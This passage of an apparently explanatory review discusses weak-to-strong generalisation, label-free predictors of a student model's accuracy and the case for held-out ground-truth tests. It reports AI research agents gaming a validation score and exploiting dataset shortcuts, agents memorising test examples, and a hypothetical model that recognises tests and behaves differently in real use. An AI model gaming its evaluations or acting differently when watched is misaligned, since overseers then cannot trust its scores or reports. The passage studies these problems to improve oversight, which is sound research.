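$$\left\| P_s(I-P_w)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,y \right\|^2$$

where $y$ is the list of correct labels. The overseer doesn't have $y$, so the researchers use $\|P_s(I-P_w)\|_{\text{op}}$ instead. This is the largest factor by which the matrix can scale any list of labels, so it describes the worst case over all possible tasks on those items. A lower value should mean a smaller shortfall.

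They tested the metric in three settings, which together cover eight datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 language models.

| Tasks | Student | Supervisors | Trained part of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular datasets | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Final layer |
| Two ETHICS datasets | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | Final layer |
| SciQ, Amazon Polarity and CosmosQA | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

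The metric had a strong rank correlation with the student's error in all three settings. It was also a better predictor than model size. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the metric still predicted the student's performance well, but size did not. The results with Qwen-7B are especially encouraging because full fine-tuning changes the representations, which the theory treats as fixed.

However, each setting has only one student, so each correlation only shows how well the metric ranks supervisors for that student on that dataset. The experiments don't test whether an overseer could use the metric to choose between students, or to predict that weak-to-strong training will work well on SciQ and badly on BoolQ. Some of the correlation may also arise because supervisors with better representations tend to give more accurate labels.

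The metric doesn't predict absolute accuracy either. Even in theory, it only limits the student's shortfall from its ceiling, and a student whose features are useless for the task can have a small shortfall because its ceiling is so low. With the same settings, a pair of models also gets the same score on the same chatbot replies whether the task is to judge politeness or factual accuracy. The true shortfall depends on the labels, and could be small for one task and large for the other.

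The results also depend on the settings. For the fully fine-tuned models, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of settings on each dataset and reported the best result. Choosing the best combination requires knowing the student's true error, so an overseer on a new task would have to use settings chosen elsewhere. This may not matter too much, because even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6.

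A more basic obstacle is that the metric requires the supervisor's internal features, which researchers can read from a small language model but not from a human rater. They could substitute another model for the rater, but would then have to show that its blind spots match the rater's.

### Overlap density

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the explanation in the training data. They suppose that an item can contain an easy pattern, which both the supervisor and the student can use, a hard pattern, which only the student can use, or both. The supervisor labels an item reliably if it contains the easy pattern. If the item also contains the hard pattern, the student can learn how that pattern relates to the reliable label. It can then answer items that contain only the hard pattern, which the supervisor gets wrong.

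In a set of film reviews, for instance, "terrible" might be an easy sign of a negative review and sarcasm a hard one. A weak supervisor correctly labels a sarcastic review that also includes "terrible", and the student learns something about sarcasm from it. The overlap density is the share of training items that contain both the easy and the hard pattern.

Nobody marks these patterns in real data, so Shin and colleagues estimate them:

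1. They record how confident the supervisor is in each label and treat the least confident items as having only the hard pattern.
2. They compare each remaining item with those hard items, using the inner product of their representations. The item's overlap score is the largest absolute value it reaches with any of them.
3. They count items with high scores as overlapping. A statistical method that looks for a sudden change in the values sets both cutoffs.

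They tested the idea on 19 language datasets with the same pair of models that EleutherAI used, but trained only linear probes on the student. They also used nine datasets where a combination of simple labelling sources replaced the weak model. From each dataset they built training sets with different proportions of detected overlap and measured the student's accuracy.

Accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlapping items. In a simulation where the true patterns were known, most of the improvement was on items with only the hard pattern, as the theory predicts. These results are better evidence than a correlation between datasets, because the researchers varied the mix of data themselves.

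But the size of the effect depended on the dataset. Shin and colleagues describe three regimes, in which the student did worse than its supervisor, did about as well or slightly better, or came close to its ceiling. They attribute the poor results to too few overlapping items or to errors in detecting them. When a dataset has few overlapping items, a training set with a high proportion of them must also be small, which could itself hurt the student. An overseer would want to know in advance which regime a new dataset belongs to, but the researchers identified the regimes by scoring students against correct labels.

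The detection method also assumes that the supervisor is unsure when it has no easy pattern to rely on. A supervisor with a systematic bias may be confident and wrong, and the algorithm would then treat its mistakes as reliable labels. Systematic errors are the ones a student is most likely to imitate, so the method may fail where the overseer most needs a warning.

Overlap density seems more useful for choosing data. Shin and colleagues created two sources, one with 90% detected overlap and the other with 10%, and used an algorithm that samples more from whichever source seems to have more overlap while occasionally testing the other. On Amazon Polarity and DREAM, this produced better students than random sampling. They don't expect the same result on every dataset. The two sources also differed much more in overlap than those an overseer would usually find.

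### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Machine-learning researchers have studied the more general problem of estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Any such estimate needs an assumption about how the new data relate to the correct answers. Suppose a student gives a yes-or-no answer for each of a set of chatbot replies, and we score those answers both by whether a rater would approve of the reply and by whether the reply is true. The student might be 90% accurate on the first measure and 60% on the second. But its answers, confidence and activations are the same under both measures, so we cannot use any quantity computed from them to determine which of the two tasks it has learned.

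*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes a method called ATC, which starts with labelled data from a familiar source. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 labelled items right. ATC sets a threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on exactly 800 of those items. Some wrong answers will be above the threshold, but an equal number of right ones will be below it. If the model's confidence exceeds the same threshold on 650 of 1,000 unlabelled items from a new source, the estimated accuracy is 65%. According to the paper, this estimate should be useful if the threshold transfers to the new data.

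Setting the confidence threshold requires labelled data, which is a problem in weak-to-strong training. An overseer with only weak labels can set the threshold to match the student's agreement with its supervisor, but will then be predicting agreement rather than accuracy. An overseer with correct labels for easier tasks could set a proper threshold, but would have to assume that the student's confidence relates to its accuracy in the same way on harder tasks.

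There are reasons to doubt this. Yao and colleagues found that larger students tended to have larger calibration errors when judging whether replies were harmless, so their confidence was a less accurate guide to how often they were right. They also proved that a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will be badly calibrated too. A threshold from an ordinary student would probably also overestimate the accuracy of a student trained with the confidence loss, which makes students more certain of their own answers.

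**Agreement between models.** If two models make independent mistakes, an overseer can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. Two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no items would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of items. An overseer who observed 82% agreement could infer 90% accuracy, assuming the models are equally accurate and better than chance.

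Shared mistakes make this estimate too high. If two students learn the same errors from the same supervisor, they may agree on nearly every item and both be wrong on a fifth of them. Supervisors from different model families might make less similar errors, but the overseer would still need to know how similar those errors are. Disagreement is more informative, because when two models disagree on 20% of yes-or-no items, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%.

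Agreement can also help a model report its confidence more accurately. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses it in place of correct labels. On languages outside its calibration data, the method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. But its theoretical guarantee does not hold under such shifts. One version that did well on familiar data was worse than the raw token probabilities when transferred between mathematics datasets. The paper attributes this to the relationship between token probability and agreement, which seems to change across datasets.

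**Stability under small changes.** A model that classifies images well should usually predict the same class after an image is rotated. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) defines a score called effective invariance. If the model predicts the same class for the original and the altered image, with confidences $\hat p$ and $\hat p_t$, the score is $\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t}$. If the predicted class changes, the score is 0. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the same class give a score of 0.6.

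They calculated the average score for 150 image classifiers on test sets that included sketches, blurred photographs and artistic renderings. Models with higher scores were consistently more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for rotation on the main test sets. A single model's score also rose and fell with its accuracy across unfamiliar test sets. This is some of the best evidence that a quantity calculated without labels can help predict accuracy on unfamiliar data.

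The same study also shows how a predictor can fail without warning. Deng and colleagues compared their score with Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much the model's predicted probabilities change. If the divergence predicted accuracy well, the two would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.86 on the standard ImageNet validation set, but between −0.30 and 0.13 on the other three test sets. Someone who tried the measure only on familiar data would therefore have had good reason to trust it. The researchers discovered the failure because they had correct labels for the unfamiliar data.

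Stability is also a weaker sign of accuracy for a student trained on systematic errors. A student that has learned to favour long answers will favour them confidently however the question is worded, so it would score well on stability even where that preference makes it wrong.

**Spread of representations.** *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measures how spread out a model's internal representations are. It uses known answers to build question sets on which the model's accuracy differs, then compares their average dispersion. On one dataset, dispersion rose from 0.076 to 0.089 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as accuracy rose from 30% to 100%. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 0.190 to 0.194. The small model's dispersion at 30% accuracy was more than twice the large model's at 100%, so the raw number is hard to interpret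 without labelled examples from the same model.

A model's internal features may also miss some changes in the data entirely. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that existing methods deal only with the part of a shift that the language model can capture from the text. The paper derives a bound on the effect of the missing variables. Researchers can use the bound to infer how strong those variables are if they have correct labels for the new data, but an overseer without such labels would have to guess their strength.

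### Ranking, warning and certifying

These results suggest that researchers can sometimes predict generalisation without correct labels. Whether such predictions would help an overseer depends on what kind of prediction the overseer needs and what the researchers varied in their tests.

| Predictor | What varied | What the predictor tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | Supervisors and, in synthetic tests, the task | The student's gain in regression |
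| Representation overlap | Supervisors of one student on one dataset | The order of the students' errors |
| Overlap density | The mix of training items within a dataset | The student's accuracy |
| Effective invariance | Image classifiers and test sets | Classification accuracy |

Ranking is the easiest use to justify. An overseer with 20 possible supervisors and enough correct labels to test three students could use representation overlap to choose which three supervisors' students to test. A wrong forecast would waste some of the labels, but the final decision would still depend on a test against correct labels. The overseer could also use overlap density to decide which data to collect first.

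An overseer can also use these quantities to detect some problems without correct labels. If a student almost never disagrees with its supervisor on new yes-or-no items, it can't be much more accurate than the supervisor. Two students that often contradict each other can't both be accurate, and a student that changes its answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning must be wrong at least once. However, a student can pass all three checks and still have learned its supervisor's mistakes.

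To certify a student for a new task, the overseer needs to know that the student's accuracy is above some acceptable level. None of the predictors has been shown to establish this for a language model on an unfamiliar task. Misfit comes closest because it predicts the size of the gain, but it requires the student to represent the task well, and it gives the student's final error only if the supervisor's error is known. There is good evidence for using representation overlap and overlap density in comparisons within a dataset, but the differences that worried EleutherAI were between datasets.

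To test a predictor convincingly, researchers would need to fix its formula and settings in advance, forecast the accuracy of many students on tasks not used to develop it, and only then measure that accuracy with correct labels. The tasks would need to include some where the supervisor's errors are systematic and the student's knowledge is poor, because current predictors are most likely to fail there. A predictor that passed could reduce the number of labels an overseer needs on similar tasks, but someone would still have to check whether a new task was similar enough.

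## The argument for a held-out ground-truth test

EleutherAI gives only a few sentences to its conclusion that people supervising superhuman models need a validation set with reliable labels. Written out in full, the argument seems to be:

1. How much a student improves on its supervisor, and which training method works best, vary with the task and the size of the models.
2. Researchers know of no predictor that can certify a student on a new task without correct labels.
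3. Supervising a superhuman model is a new task at a new model size. Since results vary and nobody can forecast them reliably, the overseer has to measure success on that task and at that size.
4. Measuring success requires labels that are right where the supervisor is wrong. The supervisor's own judgement is therefore not enough.

The variation is well established, but the claim about predictors applies only to what researchers can do now, and new candidate predictors keep appearing. For example, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts the gain, using 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks.

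In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that, for students that learn linearly from their labels, even unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal whether a student has beaten its supervisor without extra assumptions. In their example, each item has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The supervisor predicts $2u+z+v$. The student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u+z$.

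If the correct answer is $\tfrac12u+v$, the supervisor's average squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse than its supervisor. If the correct answer is $-(\tfrac12u+v)$, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student is better. The overseer sees the same items and predictions in both cases, so any rule for judging the student without labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The overseer could tell which case it was in if it knew the correct answer for a single item.

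Real overseers may know more than this. Li and Cai also show that knowing exactly how the supervisors' labels depend on the truth can reduce the need for correct labels, and sometimes remove it. Researchers might know this about a small regression model, but they don't know it about a human rater.

Some superhuman tasks would be newer than others. Proving theorems beyond any mathematician's ability may still be similar to the tasks in today's mathematics benchmarks, in which case results on those benchmarks would be better evidence than results on film reviews. But the overseer would need a reason to think two tasks are similar enough. SciQ and BoolQ are both question-answering datasets with yes-or-no labels, but students recovered far more of the gap on one than on the other.

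Comparing the accuracy of a student and its supervisor on yes-or-no items requires correct labels only where they disagree, because when they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose they disagree on 20% of new items, and the overseer gets correct labels for 100 of those, chosen at random. If the student is right on 75, its accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher than the supervisor's, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. A random sample of all items would need about 630 labels to be as precise. The smaller sample doesn't measure the student's overall accuracy, though, because both models may be wrong where they agree.

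The supervisor's own labels are no use for this comparison, because scoring against them counts every disagreement as a student error, even when the student is right.

Related research suggests this problem matters in practice. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested five methods for learning from weak labels on eight English text datasets. The labels came mostly from simple rules, such as keyword matches, and the student was RoBERTa-base, a small language model by current standards. All five methods beat the weak labels when the researchers used correctly labelled validation data to choose training settings and stopping points. With weakly labelled validation data, the methods barely beat the weak labels, and the chosen models were no better than models with random settings.

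Weak-to-strong students seem less fragile. EleutherAI used weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, and the students still beat their supervisors. One likely reason is that larger models have more pretraining to draw on. Zhu and colleagues found that students with very little pretraining fitted the errors in the weak labels sooner and struggled to beat those labels.

### What correct labels added in OpenAI's experiments

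A validation signal can improve a student even if it never enters the training data. For example, Burns and colleagues raised PGR on the language tasks by 10 points when they used correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training.

This gain is useful but not enormous. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 90%, 10 points of PGR equal 2 points of accuracy. But the researchers achieved the gain without changing the model, the weak labels or the training method.

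They call this cheating because a real overseer would lack those labels. They also chose the stopping point by the student's score on the test set, so that score no longer independently measures how good the student is. Choosing the stopping point with a separate set of correct labels would be ordinary machine learning. EleutherAI in effect proposes to make the procedure legitimate by finding a source for those labels.

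Burns and colleagues were more careful when developing their methods. They held out GPT-4 and about half of the 22 language datasets, and they tuned settings on only eight datasets.

This makes the confidence loss's best result more convincing, because the student was GPT-4. But all 22 datasets consist of yes-or-no questions about text. Success on the held-out datasets is good evidence about similar tasks, but much weaker evidence about chess or chat preferences, where the same team got very different results.

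### Why a method needs a selection rule

Researchers in domain generalisation have a similar problem. They train a model on data from several domains and want it to work on one it has never seen, such as cartoons after training on photographs. They have no labelled data from the new domain, so they can't choose settings by testing on that domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that many papers used untested rules of thumb or didn't explain how they had chosen their settings, so they may have used the test data.

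"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, because any way of choosing them assumes something about how the new data relate to the old. An algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is therefore incomplete, since its user still has to solve part of the problem. By the same reasoning, a weak-to-strong method is incomplete if its results depend on a stopping point or a loss weight that an overseer couldn't choose without correct labels.

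Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets under three selection rules. The table gives accuracies for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features that predict the label the same way in every domain. In the coloured-digits dataset, the relationship between image and label changes from domain to domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
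|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen items from the training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Labelled items from the new domain | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On the coloured digits, IRM looked no better than ordinary training when the researchers used familiar data to choose the settings. When they used labels from the new domain instead, IRM was almost 12 points better. An overseer with only familiar data would have had no reason to prefer IRM, and wouldn't have found its best settings anyway.

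Most of the differences in the average come from this one dataset. Across the other six, ordinary training averaged 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7% under the three rules. Labels from the new domain therefore seem most valuable when the relationship between the input and the right answer changes, and much less valuable when only the appearance of the data changes. An overseer may not know in advance which kind of change to expect.

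### How many labels and how many datasets

Testing one student on one task takes a manageable number of labels. If the student's true accuracy is about 85% and the overseer wants a 95% margin of error of 3 points, the number is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.03^2} \approx 544$$

The labeled items must be a random sample from the task the overseer cares about. Stricter standards require more labels. A margin of error of 1 percentage point would take about 4,900. To be 95% confident that the student's error rate is below 1%, the overseer would need about 300 items with no mistakes, and more if the student makes any.

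It is much harder to predict performance on a new dataset from results on old ones. Take an invented study of 21 datasets with a mean PGR of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 between datasets. The standard error of the mean is $0.25/\sqrt{21}$, or about 0.05, so the study has measured the average quite well. But an overseer with a new task wants to know about that task, and the relevant range is the prediction interval:

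$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean, $s$ is the standard deviation and $k$ is the number of datasets. The multiplier $t$ depends on $k$, and is 2.09 for a 95% interval with 21 datasets. The 1 under the square root represents the differences between datasets, and the $1/k$ represents uncertainty about the mean. This is what happens if the researchers test ten times as many datasets and find the same mean and standard deviation:

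| Number of datasets | 95% interval for the mean PGR | 95% prediction interval for the next dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.39 to 0.61 | −0.03 to 1.03 |
| 210 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.01 to 0.99 |

The extra datasets make the estimate of the mean performance gap recovered (PGR) far more precise, but they hardly help predict the result on a new one, where PGR could still be anywhere from about 0 to about 1. To narrow that range, researchers would have to find out why the datasets differ, or find a method that works about equally well on all of them.

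The calculation also rests on the generous assumptions that PGRs are normally distributed and that the next dataset is a random draw from the same population as the first 21. A superhuman task is not a random draw from today's language benchmarks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Whether the labels would be better used for training

One objection is that anyone with correct labels should train on them, and Zhu and colleagues make a strong case for this. They gave COSINE, one of the best weak-label methods, correct labels only for validation, and fine-tuned other models directly on the same labels. COSINE did better with fewer than five correct labels per class, but with 10 per class, a standard lightweight fine-tuning method was ahead on three of the four text classification datasets.

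Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that the older benchmarks were too easy. They compared training on correct labels alone with training that also used weak labels. On four of six older datasets, the first method needed fewer than 200 correct labels to match the second. On two new datasets, of bank queries and product reviews, it needed more than 1,000. On a third, about unfair contract terms, it still had not caught up when the researchers ran out of correct labels.

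The two results are more similar than they appear. The bank dataset has 77 classes and the product dataset has 31, so 1,000 labels provide about 13 per class for the bank dataset and 32 for the product dataset. Weak labels stay useful for longer on such tasks partly because there are more classes to learn.

Mallen and Belrose studied the same trade-off with EleutherAI's pair of models. They trained the large model first on weak labels and then on correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget. A weak label cost a tenth as much as a correct one.

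| Budget, in units | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

An overseer who can get thousands of correct labels should therefore train only on those, at least with these models and tasks. Larger models may need far fewer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 256 to 1,024 correct labels brought out most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but were not reliably enough to do the same for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, though Mallen and Belrose caution that its earlier training may have made the test unusually easy.

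As the objection says, an overseer shouldn't use correct labels only to choose between weak-to-strong methods, but it still needs a test. A student trained on correct labels can also fail on a new task, and its score on its own training items won't reveal that. The accuracies in the table come from a separate test set, and the budget didn't include that set's correct labels. If capable models need only a few correct labels for training, the overseer can keep more for testing.

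A small set of correct labels is sometimes enough to decide how much to trust each supervisor, even when it is too small to train the student. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number of labels needed for this decision depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation. When correct labels are few and the supervisors are good enough, combining the two can beat any method that uses the correct labels alone.

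### Whether a consistent gain makes the test unnecessary

In EleutherAI's experiments, the student models outperformed their supervisors on all 21 informative datasets. One might conclude that weak-to-strong training is safe to use without checking, even if the size of the gain is unpredictable.

A run of 21 successes doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If the true rate were 13%, such a run would still happen about once in 20 times. This calculation again assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, and the gain can disappear when the new task comes from a different population.

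*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports an experiment in which a supervisor trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs labeled images with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor, although the same set-up gave a positive PGR on uncorrupted images. An overseer who had tested it only on clean images would have expected the student to outperform its supervisor, and would have been wrong for most of the corruptions.

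Whether a student outperforms its supervisor can also depend on when training stops. In simulations with plentiful data in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, students beat their supervisors early in training, but their accuracy often fell afterwards to the supervisor's level or below. An overseer would need some signal of when to stop.

A student may beat its supervisor and still not be accurate enough to use. A student with 71% accuracy improves on a supervisor with 70%, but nobody should trust it to decide whether code is safe to run. To know whether a student is good enough for a particular use, the overseer needs to know its accuracy on that use.

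### Whether understanding or close analogies could replace the test

Engineers understand their materials well enough to predict how a new bridge design will behave without testing every bridge to destruction. A good theory of weak-to-strong generalisation could in principle let researchers make similar predictions about oversight methods. Burns and colleagues want such a theory, arguing that benchmark scores alone can't provide the trust needed in high-stakes settings and that researchers also need to know when and why their methods work. Their open questions include whether anyone can estimate generalisation error without labels, and whether scaling laws can predict it across many orders of magnitude.

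The theory is not there yet. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write that the mechanisms "have remained poorly understood" and propose three of their own:

- The supervisor may fit its training data too closely, and stronger regularisation in the student can correct for this.
- The student's regularisation may suit the task better than the supervisor's.
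- The student may learn easy features from the supervisor and get harder ones from its own pretraining.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes another mechanism, which can work even when the student has no structural advantage over its supervisor. A limit on a resource, such as the number of weakly labelled examples, can be strict enough to stop the student from learning the supervisor's errors while still letting it learn the correct signal.

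Both papers prove their results in simple models, such as linear regression. They show that each mechanism can produce a gain, but not which mechanisms operate in a large language model on a given task. The difference matters in practice because, if a gain depends on a bottleneck, more weak labels could eliminate the gain, while an overseer who attributed it to pretraining might see no harm in adding them.

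Close analogies are the other possible substitute. Burns and colleagues recommend making experiments more like the real problem, listing the remaining differences, and checking whether results change when the assumptions do. This is sensible, and it may be all that researchers can do before superhuman models exist. But an overseer who relies on analogies is much like someone who chooses settings by leaving out one training domain at a time. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, that rule gave ordinary training the worst average of the three selection rules. This is only one comparison, and its image tasks are very different from superhuman ones, but it shows that tuning a method on some unfamiliar domains doesn't always make it work well on the next.

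A better theory would weaken the premise about label-free predictors and could greatly reduce the number of tests an overseer needs. But researchers would first need correct labels to test the theory's predictions, as they would for any label-free predictor.

### Whether variation will shrink as models grow

If larger models bring every task close to its ceiling, the differences between tasks will matter much less. With 21 datasets, a mean PGR of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the prediction interval for the next dataset would be about 0.84 to 1.06. An overseer might reasonably skip the test in that case, if the new task were similar and the ceiling high enough.

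There is some evidence for this. With the confidence loss, OpenAI's largest students came close to their ceilings on many language datasets, even with the smallest supervisors. Mallen and Belrose also report results suggesting that it takes less supervision to draw out what larger models have learned, but they call their evidence on scaling weak.

The evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. PGR fell with student size on chess, and it stayed low on chat preferences even for large students. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily, which could make results on some tasks worse as models improve. It seems quite possible that variation will shrink on tasks that resemble pretraining text and persist elsewhere. Researchers can check by measuring how much results vary at each new model size on tasks with known answers, so this objection is a reason to keep testing for now.

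### What a passed test leaves open

A held-out test measures how a student performs on items like those in the test, under the same conditions, but provides little evidence about its performance on other kinds of data. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from biology, where models learned to predict gene-expression effects from indirect measurements. The models learned useful patterns within one biological setting but failed on measurements from other points in time. A more flexible model did better in the original setting but still failed on the later data, where its $R^2$ was −0.155, worse than predicting the average every time. The overseer therefore needs to notice when the task changes and get new labels.

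A student that passes the test may also become unreliable when another model trains against its judgements. A reward model may judge 90% of ordinary replies correctly, but reinforcement learning searches for replies that score highly, and it may find the unusual ones that the reward model gets wrong. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models, and list robustness to this pressure as an open question. Repeatedly using one test set to choose between methods causes a related problem, because the winning method may just happen to suit that set.

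Finally, a test assumes that the model answers test items as it would answer the same questions in real use. A model that could recognise tests and had a reason to behave differently in them could pass and then act otherwise. Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained base models will not have long-term goals and so will not deceive their developers in this way, but they say researchers need to check this. More test items of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too.

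## What happens when the validation score is optimised

An overseer with a reliable validation score will probably use it many times, because each score suggests something else to try. In their April 2026 experiment, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods over hundreds of hours and let them request as many PGR scores as they wanted.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings and code through a forum. Each began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Their job was to train Qwen3-4B-Base as well as possible using labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. These were the data for the three tasks, each with an in-distribution test (similar to the training data) and an out-of-distribution one:

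| Task | Training data and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference (which reply is better) | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics (whether an answer is right) | DAPO-Math-17K | Competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding (whether a program is right) | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

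The researchers limited the search to chat preferences because the agents had found ways to score well on the other two tasks without using the weak labels or the student's knowledge.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the researchers kept to four methods while the agents could try anything, but the difference is still very large. Correct labels also determined which of the agents' ideas were kept, even though the student never trained on them.

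### How a test set becomes a validation set

Picking the best of many noisy scores favours methods that scored well partly by luck, and the size of this bias depends on how many methods the researchers try.

Suppose $k$ methods are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. On average, the best score is too high by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

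If $\sigma$ is 0.06 in PGR, the sampling error from the earlier example with a wide performance gap, this is about 0.18 for 100 methods and 0.22 for 1,000. If all the methods had a true PGR of 0.5, the best of 100 might score about 0.65, then about 0.5 on a fresh test. The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts, so this kind of luck probably doesn't explain much of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 unless the scores were extremely noisy.

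The formula applies to a fixed list of methods, but each score influenced what the agents tried next, so a method could gradually adapt to the particular items in the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited scoring their test set was essentially a validation set. Some agents also tried to game the score, and limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, at around 10 submissions in hundreds of hours.

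An overfitted method might consist of many small tricks. To check for this, the researchers measured the length of each method's code and had Claude rate its complexity. Complexity rose with PGR early in the search, then stayed almost the same while PGR continued to rise. This is only weak evidence against overfitting, because a simple method can also depend on a quirk of one dataset.

Choosing the final method on separate data should reduce the effect of luck. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, reproduced an earlier finding that test performance gets worse when agents search for longer and report their own scores. The decline disappeared when the researchers used a hidden and consistent evaluation, with one set of data to guide the search and another to choose the final submission. They think the decline came mostly from noise, such as lucky splits of the data, rather than memorisation.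 They warn that true overfitting may become a problem when agents have more computing power.

Telling agents that a hidden test exists may also help. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to detect and segment passages in Quran recitations. When the researchers told the agents in one paragraph that they would use held-out data, the agents stopped memorising examples, and a large gap between their raw scores disappeared. Their programs still differed in how well they handled rare events.

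### Why out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the labels in a dataset without measuring what the labels are supposed to measure. Researchers often use out-of-distribution tests to find shortcuts, because a pattern that holds in one dataset often fails in another. But Wen and colleagues found that, on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the datasets also scored well on the out-of-distribution tests.

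For example, suppose someone builds a mathematics dataset by taking correct solutions and inserting a mistaken step into half of them. The wrong solutions will tend to be longer, so a model can do fairly well by preferring short ones. If the same person builds a test from much harder problems in the same way, the shortcut will still work, because it depends on how the person made the dataset rather than on how hard the problems are.

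An out-of-distribution test can only expose shortcuts that stop working under the particular change it makes. The coding test changed the difficulty but used the same collection of problems. The researchers balanced right and wrong programs at every difficulty level so that difficulty alone could not predict the label, but they did not foresee the patterns that the agents found.

The chat test was stronger in this respect because its out-of-distribution items came from different datasets. But the agents' scores also covered those items, and a dataset is no longer held out once its scores guide the search, however different it is from the training data.

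### Transfer to mathematics and coding

The researchers got better evidence by taking methods the agents had found on chat preferences and applying them to mathematics and coding. Both of these datasets had known shortcuts, which made them bad places to search for methods, but a method developed on chat could not have been fitted to those shortcuts. The researchers could retune each method's settings but not add or remove components. If they used the test scores for this tuning, the results are slightly too optimistic.

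Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the method that did best on chat had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding result is half the chat result but about twice what the researchers had achieved by hand. The other method they tested reached 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on coding.

Wen and colleagues plausibly attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, meaning its answers before any training on the task. These predictions were much worse for coding than for mathematics. An overseer who knew this in advance might have predicted the problem, but the chat score did not indicate it.

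These results fit the argument for testing on the actual task. The best method did well on mathematics, so the search did find something general. But even that method's chat score would have predicted its coding score poorly.

### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

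Anthropic's summary calls the method that failed in production the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the "winning method". The full report by Wen and colleagues describes it only as one of the top-performing ideas and identifies it as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. A different method reached 0.97. The failure therefore shows that one successful method did not transfer, but leaves open whether the best one would have.

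EM posterior corrects the weak labels before the student learns from them:

1. It asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. The strength of the student's preference gives a starting probability for each reply.
2. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each item, using signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the two models agree.
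3. It combines the two with Bayes' rule to produce a new label.
4. It trains the student on the new labels, then uses the student's improved predictions to repeat the process.

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and prefers reply A. If the untrained student gives B a 90% chance of being better, Bayes' rule gives

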